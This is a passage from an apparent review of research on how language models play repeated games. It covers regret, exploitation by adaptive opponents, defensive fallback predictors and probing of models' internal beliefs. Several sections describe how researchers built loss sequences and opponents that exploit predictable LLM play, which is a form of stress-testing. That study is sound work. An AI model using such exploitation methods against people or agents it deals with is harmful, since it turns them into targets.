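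Recordings of informed experts aren't enough, however many there are. Counterfactual teaching, the method Ortega and colleagues propose, needs a live expert. The model acts and is then penalised according to how little probability it gave to the action an informed expert would have taken. If the model plays B where the recorded expert played A, the recording doesn't contain the partner's response to B. Another recording that starts with B might contain a response, but that partner may well have followed the other convention.

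Even with the right beliefs, the resulting player isn't ideal. It amounts to Thompson sampling, in which the player draws a convention at random according to its current belief, then plays as an expert would under that convention. Under broad conditions, its play eventually matches the expert's. But it explores only through these random draws and doesn't plan moves to test its partner. The experts already knew the convention and had no reason to test for it, so their records contain no examples of such moves.

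Incoherence can't arise if the model makes only one move. It's also small if the recorded players followed up about as well as the model would. A database of grandmaster games should therefore cause less incoherence than a mixture of grandmaster and beginner games, provided the model predicts the grandmasters' moves accurately.

### What reinforcement learning changes

Reinforcement learning on outcomes should repair both self-delusion and incoherence, at least on the tasks it covers, because the model makes its own attempts without inside knowledge and the results determine which ones are reinforced. The findings of Sinha and colleagues are consistent with this. Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering weren't affected by errors in their history, even when every earlier answer was wrong. But their history also left out their reasoning from previous turns,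 which may be what protected them. Removing earlier turns also helped models without this training.

Other kinds of post-training can also train a model on text that was written using information the model isn't shown. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 800 correct answers it had written while seeing the full solutions, but didn't show it the solutions during fine-tuning. Its score on AIME24, a set of competition mathematics problems, fell from 54.8 to 20.2. When the model was instead fine-tuned on 800 correct answers it had written without seeing the solutions, its score fell only to 51.0.

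The guided answers were short and expressed little doubt. In a comparison on 100 problems, they averaged about nine words like "wait" and "maybe", while unguided answers averaged about 180. A model that copies this style commits to an approach early, as if the approach were already known to work. Reinforcement learning on outcomes raised the AIME24 score slightly, to 56.0.

Training a model on its own attempts doesn't prevent this if the teacher has information that the model lacks. In *Self-Distilled RLVR* (Yang, Qin and colleagues, 2026), a model made its own attempts, and the teacher was a copy of the model that could see a reference solution. Accuracy peaked within 10 to 20 training steps and then declined. The trained model began to refer to a "reference solution" that it had not been shown.

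This raises a concern about counterfactual teaching, which also relies on an informed teacher. In theory, the teacher's advice should average out to the best possible prediction without the hidden information. Yang and colleagues agree about the average, but argue that each update also pulls the model toward a particular hidden answer, and that these pulls may not cancel out over training. In their own method, the outcome determines whether an update makes a token more or less likely, and the informed copy affects only the size of the update.

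*One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of such methods, considers a teacher's extra information safe if the student can infer it from what it observes when it acts, and harmful if the student has to assume it. By that criterion, it is probably safe for the teacher to know a partner's convention, because the student can learn it from the partner's replies over time. Knowing an opponent's poker hand is riskier, since the student usually has to act before seeing the hand and may never see it.

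It is uncertain how much of this applies to today's language models, because Douglas and colleagues worked with small networks and synthetic games. They name full-scale language models as the next step. Karwowski and Douglas still describe the relationship between prompting a model toward a goal and training it by reinforcement learning as an open problem. A model that has learned from coding tasks to check its earlier guesses against results may well do the same in a negotiation. But retraining corrects its expectations only for the situations it has acted in, and compiler errors contain no information about how a buyer will respond to a high opening price.

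## Can next-token prediction hold up against an opponent who adapts?

Nobody in the last section's games was trying to beat the model. The padlock's code was fixed, and the opponent at noughts and crosses moved at random. A poker player or a rival bidder can study how the model plays and look for moves that exploit it. Such an opponent needn't behave like anyone in the training text, so a model could predict that text perfectly and still lose.

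Mohri, Sanford and colleagues (2026) work out when this happens in *Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization*. Their model only predicts the opponent's next move, and the player then uses the forecast and the payoffs to pick a reply, as in the rock-paper-scissors table. The model doesn't imitate an expert or read its own past moves, so self-delusion can't arise, and any remaining problem comes from the opponent.

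### Regret

It is hard to say what counts as a good score against an unknown opponent, because some opponents are easy and others aren't. Online learning, the branch of computer science that studies repeated decisions, handles this by comparing the player with a simple alternative facing the same moves. Let θₜ be the opponent's move in round t and U(a, θₜ) the payoff of action a. The player may randomise, so let πₜ be its probabilities in round t and U(πₜ, θₜ) the expected payoff. The regret over T rounds is

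regret = maxₐ (1/T) Σₜ [U(a, θₜ) − U(πₜ, θₜ)]

Regret is how much more per round the player would have earned with the best single action, chosen in hindsight. Suppose the opponent writes down 0 or 1 each round and the player gets a point for guessing it. The opponent plays 1, 1, 0, 1 and the player guesses 0, 1, 1, 1, which earns 2 points. Guessing 1 every time would have earned 3, so the regret is 1/4. Regret can also be negative. A player who correctly guesses every symbol of 0, 1, 0, 1 earns 1 point per round, while guessing the same symbol every time would have earned 1/2, so the regret is −1/2.

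A method has low regret if its average regret shrinks towards zero as the game gets longer. Regret compares the method only with the best single fixed action, which is a modest benchmark, but the guarantee holds however the opponent chooses its moves.

### Why a predictable player loses

If the opponent's moves come from the model's training distribution, and the model has learned that distribution perfectly, then best-responding to its forecasts does at least as well on average over the whole game as any action fixed in advance. This is because the best response in each round earns at least as much on average as any other action.

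Mohri and colleagues state this as an expected regret of at most zero, which is slightly too strong, because regret is measured against a choice picked after the game. If the opponent flips a fair coin 100 times, every way of guessing gets 50 right on average, but always guessing the side that came up more often would have got about 54. That difference of 0.04 a round shrinks in longer games, so the argument still holds.

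The result fails once the opponent can choose its moves. A best response is deterministic, so the same history always leads to the same guess. An opponent who knows the player's method can therefore predict every guess and play the other symbol, leaving the player with a score of zero. One of the two symbols must appear in at least half the rounds, so always guessing it would have scored at least 1/2 a round. The player's regret per round is therefore at least 1/2, however long the game lasts.

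Suppose the player guesses whichever symbol has been more common so far, and guesses 1 when the counts are tied. The opponent always plays the opposite of the guess, so it starts with 0. The player then guesses 0 and the opponent plays 1, which ties the counts again, and the cycle repeats. The opponent's moves follow a regular pattern of 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, yet the player gets every one wrong. A better forecaster would spot the alternation, but the opponent would then break it.

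A better model doesn't help here because the weakness is in how the forecast is turned into a guess. A forecast of 51% for symbol 1 leads to the same guess as a forecast of 99%, and the opponent only needs to know the guess. The bot in Brockbank and Vul's experiment works similarly, although it has to estimate its opponent's habits by counting.

### Adding some chance

The repair is to randomise. In a quantal response, the player chooses better actions more often but not always. If μ is the forecast, the probability of action a is proportional to

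exp(U(a, μ) / η)

where η controls the amount of randomness. When η is close to zero this is almost a best response, and when η is very large it is almost a random pick. Mohri and colleagues set η to 1/√T.

They combine this with a simple forecaster called a Pólya urn. The urn starts with one ball for each symbol, and each time the opponent plays a symbol, it gains another ball for that symbol. The forecast for a symbol is its share of the balls. After 1, 1, 0, the urn holds three balls marked 1 and two marked 0, so the forecast for 1 is 3/5. In a game of 100 rounds, η is 0.1, so guessing 1 has a weight of e⁶ ≈ 403 and guessing 0 has a weight of e⁴ ≈ 55. The player therefore chooses 1 with probability 403/458, or about 0.88.

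Mathematicians have known for decades that a closely related rule, the Hedge algorithm, has low regret. Hedge gives each action a weight of exp(S/√T), where S is the total payoff that action would have earned so far. The urn player is bolder early on, because the urn's proportions swing widely when it holds few balls. Hedge multiplies each total by the same small number, 1/√T, throughout the game, so after 1, 1, 0 it chooses symbol 1 with probability only 0.52. Near the end of the game the two rules are almost the same. The urn player's regret is at most of order (log T + log |A|)/√T, where |A| is the number of actions.

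Against the urn player, an opponent who always picks the less likely symbol again produces 0, 1, 0, 1. But the player now averages about 46 correct guesses in 100 instead of none, while a fixed guess gets 50. This may not be the worst opponent. For two symbols, the bound in Mohri and colleagues' proof is 0.28 per round over 100 rounds and 0.05 per round over 10,000.

Language models already have a setting for randomness, called temperature, and Mohri and colleagues describe a quantal response in the guessing game as sampling at temperature η. This only loosely resembles ordinary temperature sampling, which uses the logarithms of the probabilities and, at a temperature of 0.1, would choose symbol 1 with probability 0.98 in the example. Raising a chatbot's temperature therefore doesn't automatically give it Hedge's guarantee.

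Randomness doesn't protect a model that ignores what its opponent is doing, either. If a model always gives symbol 1 a probability of one third, a quantal response with η = 0.1 guesses 1 only 3% of the time, so an opponent who always plays 1 wins nearly every round.

### A good predictor with a fallback

The urn, by contrast, ignores the order of the moves, so it earns much less than a good predictor when the opponent follows a pattern. Mohri and colleagues show how to get most of the benefit of both. Their procedure starts with any prediction model and, before each round, recalculates how that model and the urn would have done so far. The player uses the model's forecasts unless the model's regret exceeds the urn's by more than a set margin, in which case the player switches to the urn for the rest of the game.

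After s rounds the margin is

log|A| / √T + √(8(1 + α) log T / s)

where α is a number the designer chooses. A larger α makes false alarms rarer. If the opponent's moves really do come from the training distribution, the original model will seldom do so badly by chance, so the fallback hardly ever comes into use. If the moves come from somebody exploiting the model, its losses trigger the switch before they do lasting damage. The worst-case regret is of order

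(log(|A|T) + √((1 + α) log T)) / √T

which shrinks to zero as T grows.

The cost in prediction is tiny. Total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to the same event, is at most |A|/T^α between the repaired model and the original. With two actions, 1,000 rounds and α = 1, that is 0.002. (The abstract calls the two exponentially close, but this bound falls only as a power of T.)

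This theorem is encouraging for repairing predictors, but it also shows how little next-token training does to produce a safe player. An exploitable model and its repaired version can be so similar on the training distribution that, as Mohri and colleagues acknowledge, no training procedure could efficiently distinguish them using samples. Training on those samples therefore does almost nothing to favor the safe version, and whether a model ends up safe will depend on the network's design, other data, or luck.

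The guarantee is also only useful in long games. In the example with 1,000 rounds, the margin stays above 1 for more than 100 rounds, and since payoffs in the guessing game lie between 0 and 1, the switch can't happen before then. A negotiation with ten offers would end too soon for the switch to happen. Designers could choose a smaller margin, but that would cause more false alarms, and no method can reliably distinguish an exploiter from bad luck in a handful of rounds. Calculating regret also requires the payoffs, although the researchers give a version for games with two symbols that works without them.

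### When the model can't see the whole game

A language model can only take in a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. If the window holds only the latest part of the game, the repair can become impossible.

The proof uses a de Bruijn sequence, a loop of symbols that contains every string of a given length exactly once. For strings of length two, one such loop is 0, 0, 1, 1, which contains 00, 01, 11 and, wrapping from the end to the start, 10. Suppose a model has learned this loop and its window holds two symbols. After 00 it predicts 1, which is correct for the loop. If an opponent plays 0 forever, the window contains 00 in every round, so the model always predicts 1 and is always wrong. A window of three symbols would contain 000, which never occurs in the loop, so the model could detect the change, but a window of two contains only 00, which does occur in the loop.

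In the general version, one process follows the loop and another always does the opposite, but windows of the right length look the same in both. A player who keeps following the loop loses badly to the opposite process, but can't guard against that process and still predict the loop well. Mohri and colleagues prove that for some models with a window half as long as the game, any replacement with the same window either differs from the original by more than 1/24 in total variation distance or has regret above 1/24 against some opponent. These bounds don't shrink in longer games if the window is still half the game's length.

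A longer context window solves the problem. If the repaired model can see Δ more symbols than the original, its regret falls as 1/√Δ, apart from logarithmic factors, and the total variation distance is at most 1/Δ^α. The regret bound is loose, though. In a game of 100,000 rounds with α = 1, it guarantees a regret of at most 0.46 with 1,000 extra symbols and 0.17 with 10,000. The first figure is hardly better than the 1/2 of a fully exploited player. A hundred rounds of rock-paper-scissors fit easily into a modern prompt, so the window limit matters mainly for long-running agents that have to drop or shorten their history.

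### Building and training the safe version

Today's language models are transformers, networks whose layers use attention to combine information from earlier tokens. Mohri and colleagues show that a transformer needs only four extra layers to carry out the repair approximately. Attention can average over a sequence, so one attention head computes the urn's forecast from the share of each symbol so far. Later layers work out which plays each forecast would have led to, compare the resulting regrets, and check whether the difference ever crossed the margin. The proof, which gives some of the construction only in outline, shows that suitable weights exist but not that training would produce them.

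To test this, the researchers trained three small transformers, each with three layers and a context of 1,024 symbols. The first learned from sequences in which the probability of a 1 was 1/3 in the first half and 2/3 in the second. The second learned from urn sequences. The third learned from the first model's sequences plus the urn sequences on which that model had done badly, with the loss counted only from the point where its regret crossed a threshold.

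On the original distribution, the third model kept the first one's regret of about −0.16. This is close to ideal, because a player who knows about the change at half-time guesses right two thirds of the time, while a fixed guess is right half the time on average. The third model's regret was close to zero or below on all eight test distributions, which included other orders of the two halves, constant probabilities, and four that drifted in waves. Its next-symbol probabilities differed from the first model's by 0.020 on average, compared with 0.016 between two copies of the first model trained from different random starting points. Over whole sequences the distance was 0.76, compared with 0.42 for the two copies, so the third model is not nearly as close to the first as the theorem allows.

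The experiment shows that a small network can learn the fallback if the training data include examples of when to use it. But the test sequences were random bits that nobody chose in response to the model's guesses, so the experiment did not include the adaptive opponent that motivates the theory.

### What happened when researchers tested language models

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, had already measured the regret of commercial models. Each round, they showed the model the loss that every action would have brought in each earlier round, and asked for its probability of choosing each action next. They told it to use the history but not how, and didn't mention regret. They mainly tested GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and ran some tests on GPT-3.5 Turbo, Mixtral-8x7b and Llama-3-70B. These models are now several generations old, and all of them had been post-trained,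 so the results can't show what pretraining alone does.

Regret stayed low in most tests, where losses were random or rose and fell in a pattern, and GPT-4 sometimes did better than standard low-regret algorithms. It also did well in repeated games among copies of a model, which included six well-known types of two-player game and 100 randomly generated games for three or four players. When asked to explain its choices, GPT-4 tended to describe adding up or averaging past payoffs and then randomising, which is roughly what Hedge does.

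Longer games were harder. In the 500-round games, the prompt listed only each action's total loss, to save space. With uniformly random losses, GPT-4o's total regret grew roughly as T^0.85, where T is the number of rounds, compared with T^0.60 for follow-the-regularised-leader, a family of algorithms that includes Hedge. At those rates, playing ten times as many rounds would multiply total regret by about 7 for GPT-4o and 4 for the algorithm. Both growth rates are sublinear, so average regret per round still falls.

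The researchers then looked for sequences that would make GPT-4 fail. Simple alternation didn't work because GPT-4 predicted the pattern, so they added noise. One action had a loss between 9 and 10 while the other had a loss that soon became small, and the two switched roles every round. They also tried an opponent much like the one that defeats a deterministic best response. After the model output its probabilities, the more probable action received a loss of 10 and the other a loss of 0. Against this opponent, a player who puts 90% probability on one action loses an average of 9 a round, while the better fixed action averages a loss of at most 5.

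In 20 repetitions of each of two sequences designed to cause failure, neither statistical test could rule out that the regret of GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo grew in proportion to the length of the game. So the models, which usually randomised sensibly, didn't do so reliably enough against an opponent who exploited their lapses. This is consistent with the theory, but the results don't show how often an ordinary opponent would find the same weakness.

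### Could low regret come from human writing?

Park and colleagues' explanation for the successes starts with the training text. A document might record how often somebody clicked on each of three films, followed by a survey answer naming their favourite. The clicks are a noisy sign of a preference that only this person knows, and the answer reflects that preference directly. A model that predicts the answer from the clicks can't be certain, so it has to spread its probability over the films.

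If the preferences and the noise follow normal distributions, the ideal predictor behaves as though it summed the evidence for each option, added random noise to each total, and picked the highest. This is a form of quantal response, and it matches a low-regret algorithm called follow-the-perturbed-leader. The randomness that protects the player comes from the predictor's uncertainty about a hidden fact. Self-delusion doesn't affect the result because each imagined document contains only one choice, at the end, so the model never treats its own earlier choices as evidence.

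The explanation requires text in which people name the option that is truly best for them, and a model that samples from its forecast instead of always choosing the most likely answer. The researchers tested it indirectly by fitting the quantal-response formula to GPT-4's play. The formula predicted GPT-4's regret well when regret was low, but not when GPT-4 failed. They suggest that GPT-4 could follow such a rule but didn't always do so. That may be right, but it doesn't explain the failures, and GPT-4 could have learned to average and randomise during its several kinds of post-training instead.

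They also proposed training a model on regret directly. The training program generates many sequences of losses, has the model play against them, and adjusts the weights to reduce its regret, with extra emphasis on the sequences where it did worst. Nobody has to supply the correct actions. Small transformers trained this way, with numbers rather than language as input, kept their regret low on both sequences where GPT-4 had failed, although GPT-4 still did better in the repeated games.

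For a network with a single attention layer, the researchers proved that the best possible weights reproduce a follow-the-regularised-leader algorithm when the player chooses a point in a ball rather than a set of probabilities. In *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model*, Park and Ozdaglar (2026) extended this to probabilities. They found weights that reproduce smoothed fictitious play, which is equivalent to Hedge here, and showed that the gradient of the training loss is zero at those weights. Training could therefore stop there, but the proof doesn't guarantee that it will.

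Later studies have mostly tried to fix the weakness rather than measure it again in newer models. In *Post-Training LLMs as Better Decision-Making Agents*, Park, Chen and colleagues (2025) had models attempt a task many times, then fine-tuned them on the attempts with the lowest regret. This improved several small open models and GPT-4o mini. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on 50-round games enabled models with 7 billion weights to match classical algorithms over 300 rounds. But the rewards were random, so no opponent was trying to exploit the models.

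In July 2026, Park and Ozdaglar still described achieving low regret as an unsolved problem for off-the-shelf language models, but the evidence they cite dates from 2024 and 2025. It is unclear whether current models would fail on the same two sequences.

### Low regret against tit-for-tat

A player with zero regret can still play badly, because regret measures how much better the player could have done if the opponent's moves had stayed the same.

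In the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs most researchers use, players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. An opponent playing tit-for-tat cooperates at first and then copies the player's previous move. Against this opponent, a player who always defects earns 5 once and then 1 a round, or 104 over 100 rounds, while a player who always cooperates earns 300.

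Regret is calculated here with the opponent's moves held fixed. The defector faced one cooperation and 99 defections, and no single action beats defecting against those moves, so it has no regret. The cooperator faced 100 cooperations, against which defecting every time would have earned 500 points, so it has a total regret of 200. But it could never have earned those 500 points, because tit-for-tat would have stopped cooperating after the first defection.

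| Player's strategy | Total payoff over 100 rounds | Total regret, opponent's moves fixed | Total regret, opponent responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 104 | 0 | 198 |
| Always cooperate | 300 | 200 | 2 |

The last column shows what Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026) call repeated policy regret in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*. It is the difference between what a player earned and what the best strategy would have earned if the opponent had responded to that strategy. Against tit-for-tat, the best strategy is to cooperate until the last round and then defect, which earns 302. The cooperator earned 2 points less than that, and the defector earned 198 less.

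In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting yields a payoff at least 1 higher than cooperating, whatever the opponent does, so every cooperative move adds at least 1 to the total regret. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues point out that any player whose average regret goes to zero must therefore end up defecting almost all the time. Park and colleagues measured regret in this game, among others, and low regret there is a sign of mutual defection.

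The forecaster in Mohri and colleagues' set-up has the same limitation. It predicts the opponent's next move only from the opponent's previous moves, so it can't represent a rule such as "copy whatever the other player did". After a long run of mutual cooperation, it would predict more cooperation, and the best response to that forecast is to defect.

No method can keep repeated policy regret, the better measure, low against every opponent. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues describe an opponent whose behaviour for the whole game depends on the player's first move. In one version, cooperating in the first round leads the opponent to cooperate from then on; in another, defecting does. The player has to move before finding out which version it faces, and cannot undo a wrong choice. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (Loftin and Oliehoek, 2022) had reached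 a related result for partners in general. The positive results in the newer paper require limits on how strongly players react to particular events in their history.

Ordinary regret is a safer guide if the opponent is also a learning algorithm. In *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018) found that in some settings any play with low ordinary regret has high policy regret, and vice versa. But they showed that a wide class of algorithms keeps both low when the opponent uses an algorithm from the same class. According to Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, that guarantee assumes opponents who barely react to recent moves and compares the player only with fixed actions. It therefore doesn't cover an opponent playing tit-for-tat, which reacts only to the latest move.

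To cooperate with such a partner, a player has to predict how its own move will change the partner's next one and give weight to later rounds. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) makes the same distinction in a more optimistic setting. An agent that predicts only the opponent's next move and responds to it can settle into an equilibrium of the single-round game, which in the prisoner's dilemma means defection. An agent that guesses the opponent's whole strategy, plans against it and revises that guess during play can approach equilibria of the repeated game, including cooperative ones, without extra training.

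Kang's proof assumes that the agent's initial beliefs don't rule out what the opponent actually does, and it excludes games such as rock-paper-scissors, in which an opponent can always beat a predictable player. In simulations of five other games, the model Qwen 3.5-27B behaved as the theory predicts, but its opponents were copies of itself using the same method, not players trying to exploit it.

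## Where do language models go wrong when they play?

In the last section's theory, the player follows a routine of forecasting the opponent's next move, looking up the payoffs and picking a reply. A language model has no such routine built in. It has to read the record of the game, form a belief about the opponent, and choose the best action given that belief. A mistake at any step results in a low score, so researchers have looked for ways to measure the steps separately.

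### Predicting Rock without playing Paper

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others know, want or are about to do. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict another agent's behaviour, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt to that agent. They measure functional theory of mind by regret relative to the best possible response to the other agent. Tests for people mostly check predictions, because someone who knows what a partner will do normally acts on that knowledge. Riemer and colleagues argue that we cannot assume a language model will do the same.

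Their simplest experiment is 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors, with the usual payoffs, against a partner who plays the same move every time. A player who explores for a few rounds and then wins the rest has regret close to 0. The researchers took each move from the model's next-token probabilities and asked it in a separate prompt to predict the partner's move. Their baseline was a small program that started without knowing the payoffs, tried the moves and kept count.

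| Player | Correct predictions | Regret per round if it had acted on its predictions | Actual regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting program | 97.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Llama-2 7B, base | 95.6% | 0.07 | 0.97 |
| Llama-2 7B Chat | 94.3% | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| Llama-2 70B, base | 96.8% | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Llama-2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |

Each partner repeated one randomly chosen move, so a player who ignored the partner would have an average regret of 1. The Llama-2 base models had about that much regret, although they correctly predicted more than 95% of the partner's moves. In early experiments, common open models spread their own moves about evenly. That is the Nash equilibrium strategy, but against a partner who always plays Rock, it scores an average of one point less per round than always playing Paper.

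These are old models, but the pattern also appears in newer ones. *ToMAS* (2026) cites a test in simulated households in which frontier models could report what a partner believed but scored 0% on the hardest tasks that required using that knowledge.

### What extra help changed

Riemer and colleagues then tried other prompts and two more games, the prisoner's dilemma and Battle of the Sexes. In Battle of the Sexes, both players want to make the same choice, but each prefers a different one. The partner again repeated a single action.

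None of the six alternative prompts gave Mixtral lower regret than reading off next-token probabilities in any of the three games. In rock-paper-scissors, posing the choice as a question raised its regret from 0.54 to 0.88 and lowered the accuracy of its predictions from 97% to 60%. With step-by-step reasoning, its regret was 0.65 and its predictions were no better than guessing. The researchers also had Mixtral predict the partner's move first, then put the prediction in the prompt. These predictions were 92% correct, but its regret was still 0.64.

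Llama-3 70B gained more from reasoning, though not reliably. Its regret in rock-paper-scissors fell from 0.44 to 0.21 with step-by-step reasoning, and to 0.12 when the prompt included three examples of good reasoning. In the prisoner's dilemma, adding the examples raised its regret from 0.89 to 2.77.

In one variation, the prompt told Llama-3 which move its partner was about to make, so the model had no need to predict. The prompt also listed the payoffs and stressed that the model should maximise its reward. Its regret in rock-paper-scissors was still 0.15, about twice that of the counting program, which was given neither the partner's move nor the payoffs. Regret fell to 0.10 when the researchers removed the payoffs from this prompt, but rose to 1.28, worse than choosing at random, when they removed the history of play instead. So the model apparently did well by repeating what had worked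 in earlier rounds, and could hardly use the payoff table to find the winning reply to a move it already knew.

In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, removing the history cut regret from 0.77 to 0.21, and removing the payoffs helped almost as much. Riemer and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of reasoning over long prompts. Another possibility is that the model was continuing its own earlier moves, as a text predictor would, so that a record of poor choices led to more of them. That would explain why the model played the prisoner's dilemma better without the history, but not why it played rock-paper-scissors so much worse.

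Agreeableness could explain the models' poor play in the prisoner's dilemma, but not in Battle of the Sexes. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is the best response to either fixed partner, and an agreeable model might prefer to cooperate. In Battle of the Sexes, matching the partner is both agreeable and profitable, yet Mixtral's regret was still about 2 points a round.

### Looking for beliefs inside the model

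A model's stated prediction may not reflect the information it has when it picks a move. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) therefore compared models' statements with the information in their internal activity. They studied three post-trained models with public weights (Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B) in three games.

In the repeated matrix games, each player picks action A or B, the payoffs are random numbers between 0 and 10, and the opponent plays A with a fixed probability that the model has to infer. In an enlarged version of Kuhn poker, three players each hold one card from a deck of 20 and bet for up to three rounds, and the highest card still in play wins. The Chameleon is a word game for four players. Everyone sees 16 possible words, and everyone except the chameleon knows which one is the secret word. Each player gives a one-word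 clue, then everyone votes on who the chameleon is. A chameleon who is caught can still win by guessing the word.

The researchers used linear probes to read the model's internal activity. A transformer computes a long list of numbers at every layer, and a linear probe is a weighted sum of such a list. The researchers fitted the weights on some games so that the sum predicted a hidden fact, such as an opponent's card, and then tested the probe on other games. They took the numbers from the last point before the model output its move. They call what the probe recovers an internal belief, but a successful probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it.

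The probes were more accurate than the models' own answers in four of five comparisons: the opponent's strategy, the game's Nash equilibrium, the opponent's card and the identity of the chameleon. The exception was the secret word, for which the researchers had to use a cruder method than a trained probe.

To check whether the probe was doing the reasoning itself, the researchers trained the same kind of linear model directly on the payoffs and past moves in Llama's prompts. This model came close to the probe on the opponent's strategy, which is little more than a count of past moves. It did no better than chance on the equilibrium and the opponent's type, where the probe did well, so Llama had done at least part of the reasoning. Anyone who judges these models only by their statements about their opponents will usually underestimate what the models have inferred.

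### Beliefs that stop moving

The models' internal beliefs were also limited, a problem Sobotka and colleagues call the observation-belief gap. In one experiment, the opponent was one of two types. When the prompt gave the probability with which each type plays A, the model only had to count moves and compare them with those probabilities, and probes of the larger models identified the type more than 75% of the time. When each type's probabilities differed between red and blue rounds, accuracy fell below 65%. When the prompt gave only each type's payoffs, the model also had to work out how a player with those payoffs would play in equilibrium, and accuracy was about as low or lower, in some cases near chance. The models could infer an opponent's strategy or a simple equilibrium separately, but couldn't reliably combine the two.

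Beliefs also changed too little as games went on. In one of the prompts, the first type plays A with probability 0.28 and the second with probability 0.63. Each A should therefore multiply the odds of the second type by 0.63/0.28 = 2.25, in round 20 just as in round 2. The researchers compared the actual changes in belief with these ideal ones. Llama's internal beliefs started out moving by about the right amount and later moved too little. (A player who made only half the correct change on a logarithmic scale would multiply the odds by 1.5 instead of 2.25.)

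The correlation between actual and ideal changes fell below half its initial value by round 10 in the matrix games, and by the third turn in poker and The Chameleon. The models' stated beliefs also drifted from the ideal, so the drift isn't just an artefact of the probes. These prompts were too short for the context window to be the cause.

Llama also remembered the opponent's moves unevenly. In round 15, a new probe quickly learned to read the opponent's first and most recent moves, but took longest with those in the middle. Against an opponent with fixed probabilities, every round is equally informative, so a player has no reason to favour the earliest and latest moves. Sobotka and colleagues warn that an opponent could exploit this by cooperating early, cheating in the middle and cooperating again near the end. They didn't test such an opponent, and a move that a probe reads more easily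 doesn't necessarily have more effect on the model's choice.

### Having the belief and choosing the wrong action

Sobotka and colleagues then measured how much better the models would have done if they had acted on their internal beliefs. In the matrix games, they calculated the best response to the probe's estimate of the opponent's strategy and compared its expected payoff with that of the model's choice. The best response had a higher expected payoff in about 95% of games for all three models. The researchers call this failure to act on available information the belief-action gap.

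The 95% figure is less damning than it sounds because it comes from comparing a definite choice with the model's spread of probabilities over A and B. In a two-action game, the right choice beats any spread that gives the wrong action even a 1% chance. The figure therefore mostly measures how often the internal belief pointed to the better action. A second result is a better measure of the size of the loss. On a scale where random play is 0% and perfect play is 100%, Llama reached only 34.4%. Acting on its internal belief would have recovered 96.2% of the shortfall.

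A score of 34.4% is very low for these games, because many of them require no belief about the opponent. In the researchers' example prompt, action B earns 9.6 or 7.9 points, depending on the opponent's move, while A earns 4.2 or 4.4, so B is always better. When payoffs are random, half of all games have an action that is always better, and those games account for more than half of the possible gain over random play. A player who took such actions when they existed and otherwise chose at random would therefore score above 50%.

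One cause was a bias toward the label A. Llama often gave the better action a probability above 0.9 when it was labeled A, but when it was labeled B the probability was much lower and varied widely. Listing B first in the prompt made no difference, so the bias was toward the letter and not the position. Stating the internal belief in the prompt reduced the bias and changed the models' choices a great deal, but it didn't consistently raise their payoffs. This matches what Riemer and colleagues found when they put predictions in the prompt.

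The researchers also tried to change the model's beliefs about its opponent directly, by adding numbers to its internal activity. They then checked whether its choices moved toward those it made when the new belief was true. The choices did so in about 70% of trials in the matrix games, where chance is 50%, and in about half of trials for gpt-oss in poker. Either the models convert beliefs into actions badly, or they choose actions using other internal information that the probe only partly captures. The payoff comparison holds in both cases.

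The probes did worst on the hardest version of the opponent-type test, yet Llama chose the best response there 94% of the time, more often than in the easier versions. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that it acted directly on the history and the payoffs, without first working out the opponent's type. But if the opponents played their equilibrium strategies, as the set-up implies, both of Llama's actions would earn the same on average. In the printed example, an opponent of the first type would play A about half the time, and either reply would then average 6.4 points. It is hard to say which choice is correct in such a game, so the 94% is weak evidence that Llama played well.

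The game records may also have made the models look worse. For the experiments on beliefs, the researchers generated the history by random play on both sides, so the prompt presented arbitrary moves as the model's own. If the payoff test used similar records, a model that tends to continue its context might have played erratically, much as Sinha and colleagues' models did worse after a history of errors.

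### Playing at random

Some games require a player to be unpredictable, and language models are bad at this even when the instructions ask for it. In *Playing games with Large language models*, Vidler and Walsh (2025) had two copies of GPT-4o mini play rock-paper-scissors and answer with one letter. In single games, the copies chose Rock 79% of the time with the basic prompt and 75% with a second version. Adding the word "randomly" to the second version raised the share to 90%, and with a further explanation that random play is optimal, it was 87%. With either addition, an opponent who always played Paper would win about nine games in ten.

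When the copies played repeated rounds with the history in the prompt, their play was more balanced on average but still depended on the wording. When the prompt listed Scissors first, they played Paper 76% of the time. In one run of 1,000 rounds, they played Rock 87% of the time and drew 80% of the rounds. One copy won 92 rounds and the other won 104, whereas players choosing each move with equal probability would have won about 333 each.

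The copies' shared bias toward Rock explains nearly all of their draws. Two players who independently choose Rock 87% of the time, Paper 12% and Scissors 1% will draw 77% of their rounds, almost the observed rate. Vidler and Walsh suggest instead that the copies had learned to avoid losing and so settled for draws, but that seems unlikely because a draw in this game earned 0 points, the same as a loss. More strikingly, neither copy took advantage of the other's bias. Each had a record of an opponent who nearly always played Rock, yet played Paper only about one round in eight.

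When Park and colleagues asked GPT-4 about its strategy, it described averaging past payoffs and then randomising. Describing a random choice is easier than making one by outputting a single letter, which requires the model to give R, P and S equal probabilities. In ordinary text, there is no reason for the three letters to be equally likely after such a prompt. Post-training could also have strengthened the preference for Rock. The experiment can't separate the effects of pretraining and post-training, since GPT-4o mini has no public base version to compare it with.

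### Cooperating easily and coordinating badly

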